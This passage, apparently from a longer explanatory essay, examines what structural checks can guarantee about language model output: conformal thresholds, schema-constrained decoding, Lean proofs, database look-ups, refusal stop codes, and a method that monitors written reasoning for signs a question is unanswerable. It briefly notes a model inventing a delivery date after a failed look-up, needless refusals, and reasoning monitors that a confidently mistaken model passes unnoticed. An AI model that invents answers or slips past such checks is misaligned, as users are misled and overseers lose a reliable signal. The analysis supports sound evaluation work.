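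The user gets no warning when the assumption fails. The system keeps answering and declining, but it makes more errors or needless refusals than its developer intended. A conformal threshold is therefore structural in how it acts on a score, but its error limit depends on an assumption about the world that the program doesn't check.

### Formats and grammars

Some checks don't rely on the model's confidence. Constrained decoding, for example, checks the output's form by blocking every token that would break a required format, whatever the prompt asks for. The format may be set by a grammar or by a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value each must contain.

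Forcing output to fit a schema can stop a model from admitting ignorance. Suppose a schema requires a birth year, and the model's next-token probabilities are 90% for "I", the start of "I don't know", 6% for "19" and 4% for "18". Blocking "I" raises the other two to 60% and 40%. The user then sees a year, with no sign that the model would probably have answered "I don't know". A developer can avoid this by allowing "unknown" as a value for the field. The schema then guarantees that an admission is possible and easy to read, but whether one appears still depends on the model.

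A model can also produce the correct format without following its instructions. In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for a positive integer under a grammar that accepted any ordinary number. The output had about a 22% probability of containing a decimal point and not being an integer.

Even with a correct grammar, generation can fail because no token is left to choose. Iturbide and colleagues had GPT-2 write a number between 0 and 1. At each step, one filter kept only the 200 most likely tokens, and another kept only those that fit the number format. After "0.7", for example, none of the 200 tokens was a digit or the end of the text, so no token passed both filters. The chance of this kind of failure was about 43%.

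A conflict between the two filters caused the errors. Iturbide and colleagues removed the errors with a program that steps back from a dead end, blocks the token that led there and tries another. As the program learned which tokens to avoid, the chance of an error approached zero, although GPT-2 understood the request no better than before.

### Proofs, records and refusal codes

A proof checker such as Lean verifies that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. If a model's proof has a gap, the checker will reject it, however persuasive or confident the accompanying text is. A rejection shows only that this proof failed. The statement might still be true, and another attempt might prove it.

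An accepted proof can also prove the wrong statement. Suppose a user wants to show that a business plan never makes a loss, and a model translates this as "income minus costs is at least zero". If the translation uses natural numbers, Lean will accept a one-line proof, because its subtraction for them stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The proof is correct, but it would also hold for a business that loses money every month. The checker cannot compare the formal statement with what the user meant, so someone has to do this.

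A failed database look-up is the closest modern equivalent of SHRDLU's message about the word "steeple". If a customer asks about order 48213 and the shop's database has no such order, the query returns nothing every time. The empty result shows only that the database has no record under that number. The customer may still have placed an order, but mistyped the number or ordered from another branch. A successful look-up likewise shows only that some record matches, and that record may be wrong.

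The failure also has to reach the user. In many chatbots, a program passes the empty result back to the model, which writes the reply. The model will usually report that it found no order, but it could invent a delivery date. A developer who wants a guarantee has to make the program send its own message when the query returns nothing.

Some services report refusals separately from the text of a reply. OpenAI's structured outputs, introduced in August 2024, put a refusal in a separate field because it wouldn't fit the developer's schema. Anthropic introduced "refusal" as a stop reason, a short code that indicates why generation ended, with its Claude 4 models in May 2025. A developer's software can detect either signal without interpreting prose and show the user a suitable message.

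These codes are mainly for policy refusals, and they show only that the service treated the exchange as a refusal. When a model writes that it doesn't know someone's birthday, the reply normally ends with the same code as a correct answer. The model or another trained classifier also usually makes the decision behind a refusal code, so the code makes a learned decision easier to read but no more reliable.

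### Can structural checks reach open-ended questions?

There is a good argument that structural checks can never detect most failures to understand. A check needs a condition that a program can evaluate by rule, such as a sum of digits or a matching record, but the text often doesn't contain what the person meant. If someone asks a chatbot to make a letter "warmer", no database lists the possible meanings, and every fluent rewrite has a valid format. Banning nonsense by rule would not work either, since people found that even "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" made sense in a suitable context.

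Checks like SHRDLU's still work in narrow areas. If a film database returns two entries for *Casino Royale*, the title alone is ambiguous, and a program can be written to always ask which film the user means. But each check covers one type of problem that a developer anticipated.

A program can act on learned signals where it has no rule of its own. Xie and colleagues' preferred method uses a model's written reasoning, in which the model often notes that information is missing even when it goes on to answer. They compiled 102 expressions of this kind, such as "impossible to determine". A program counts them every 250 tokens and divides the count by the length of the reasoning so far. If the result exceeds a threshold, the program stops the model, and the developer can have the model ask for clarification or reply "I don't know".

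The method sets the threshold conformally, using only answerable questions. It records the highest value reached during the reasoning about each question, then picks a threshold that few of these values exceed. The developer therefore doesn't have to predict how users will phrase unanswerable questions. If exchangeability holds, the method limits how often the program interrupts reasoning about an answerable question.

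On four sets of maths questions, averaged over the models tested, the program stopped 49% to 75% of attempts at unanswerable questions and 2.6% to 5.5% of attempts at answerable ones. When the models were instead prompted to answer only if they were confident, they abstained on 0.5% to 12% of the unanswerable questions.

Acting on the written reasoning narrows the gap between learned and structural designs, but the guarantee limits only needless interruptions, not the number of unanswerable questions that get through. The method did worst on a set where many models finished reasoning before the first check at 250 tokens. It also caught only about 85% as many cases as a classifier trained on examples of the unanswerable questions in each set. Xie and colleagues note that any method that relies on the written reasoning fails when that reasoning shows no sign of trouble. A model that misreads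 a question without hesitation writes none of the 102 expressions, so the program lets it continue.
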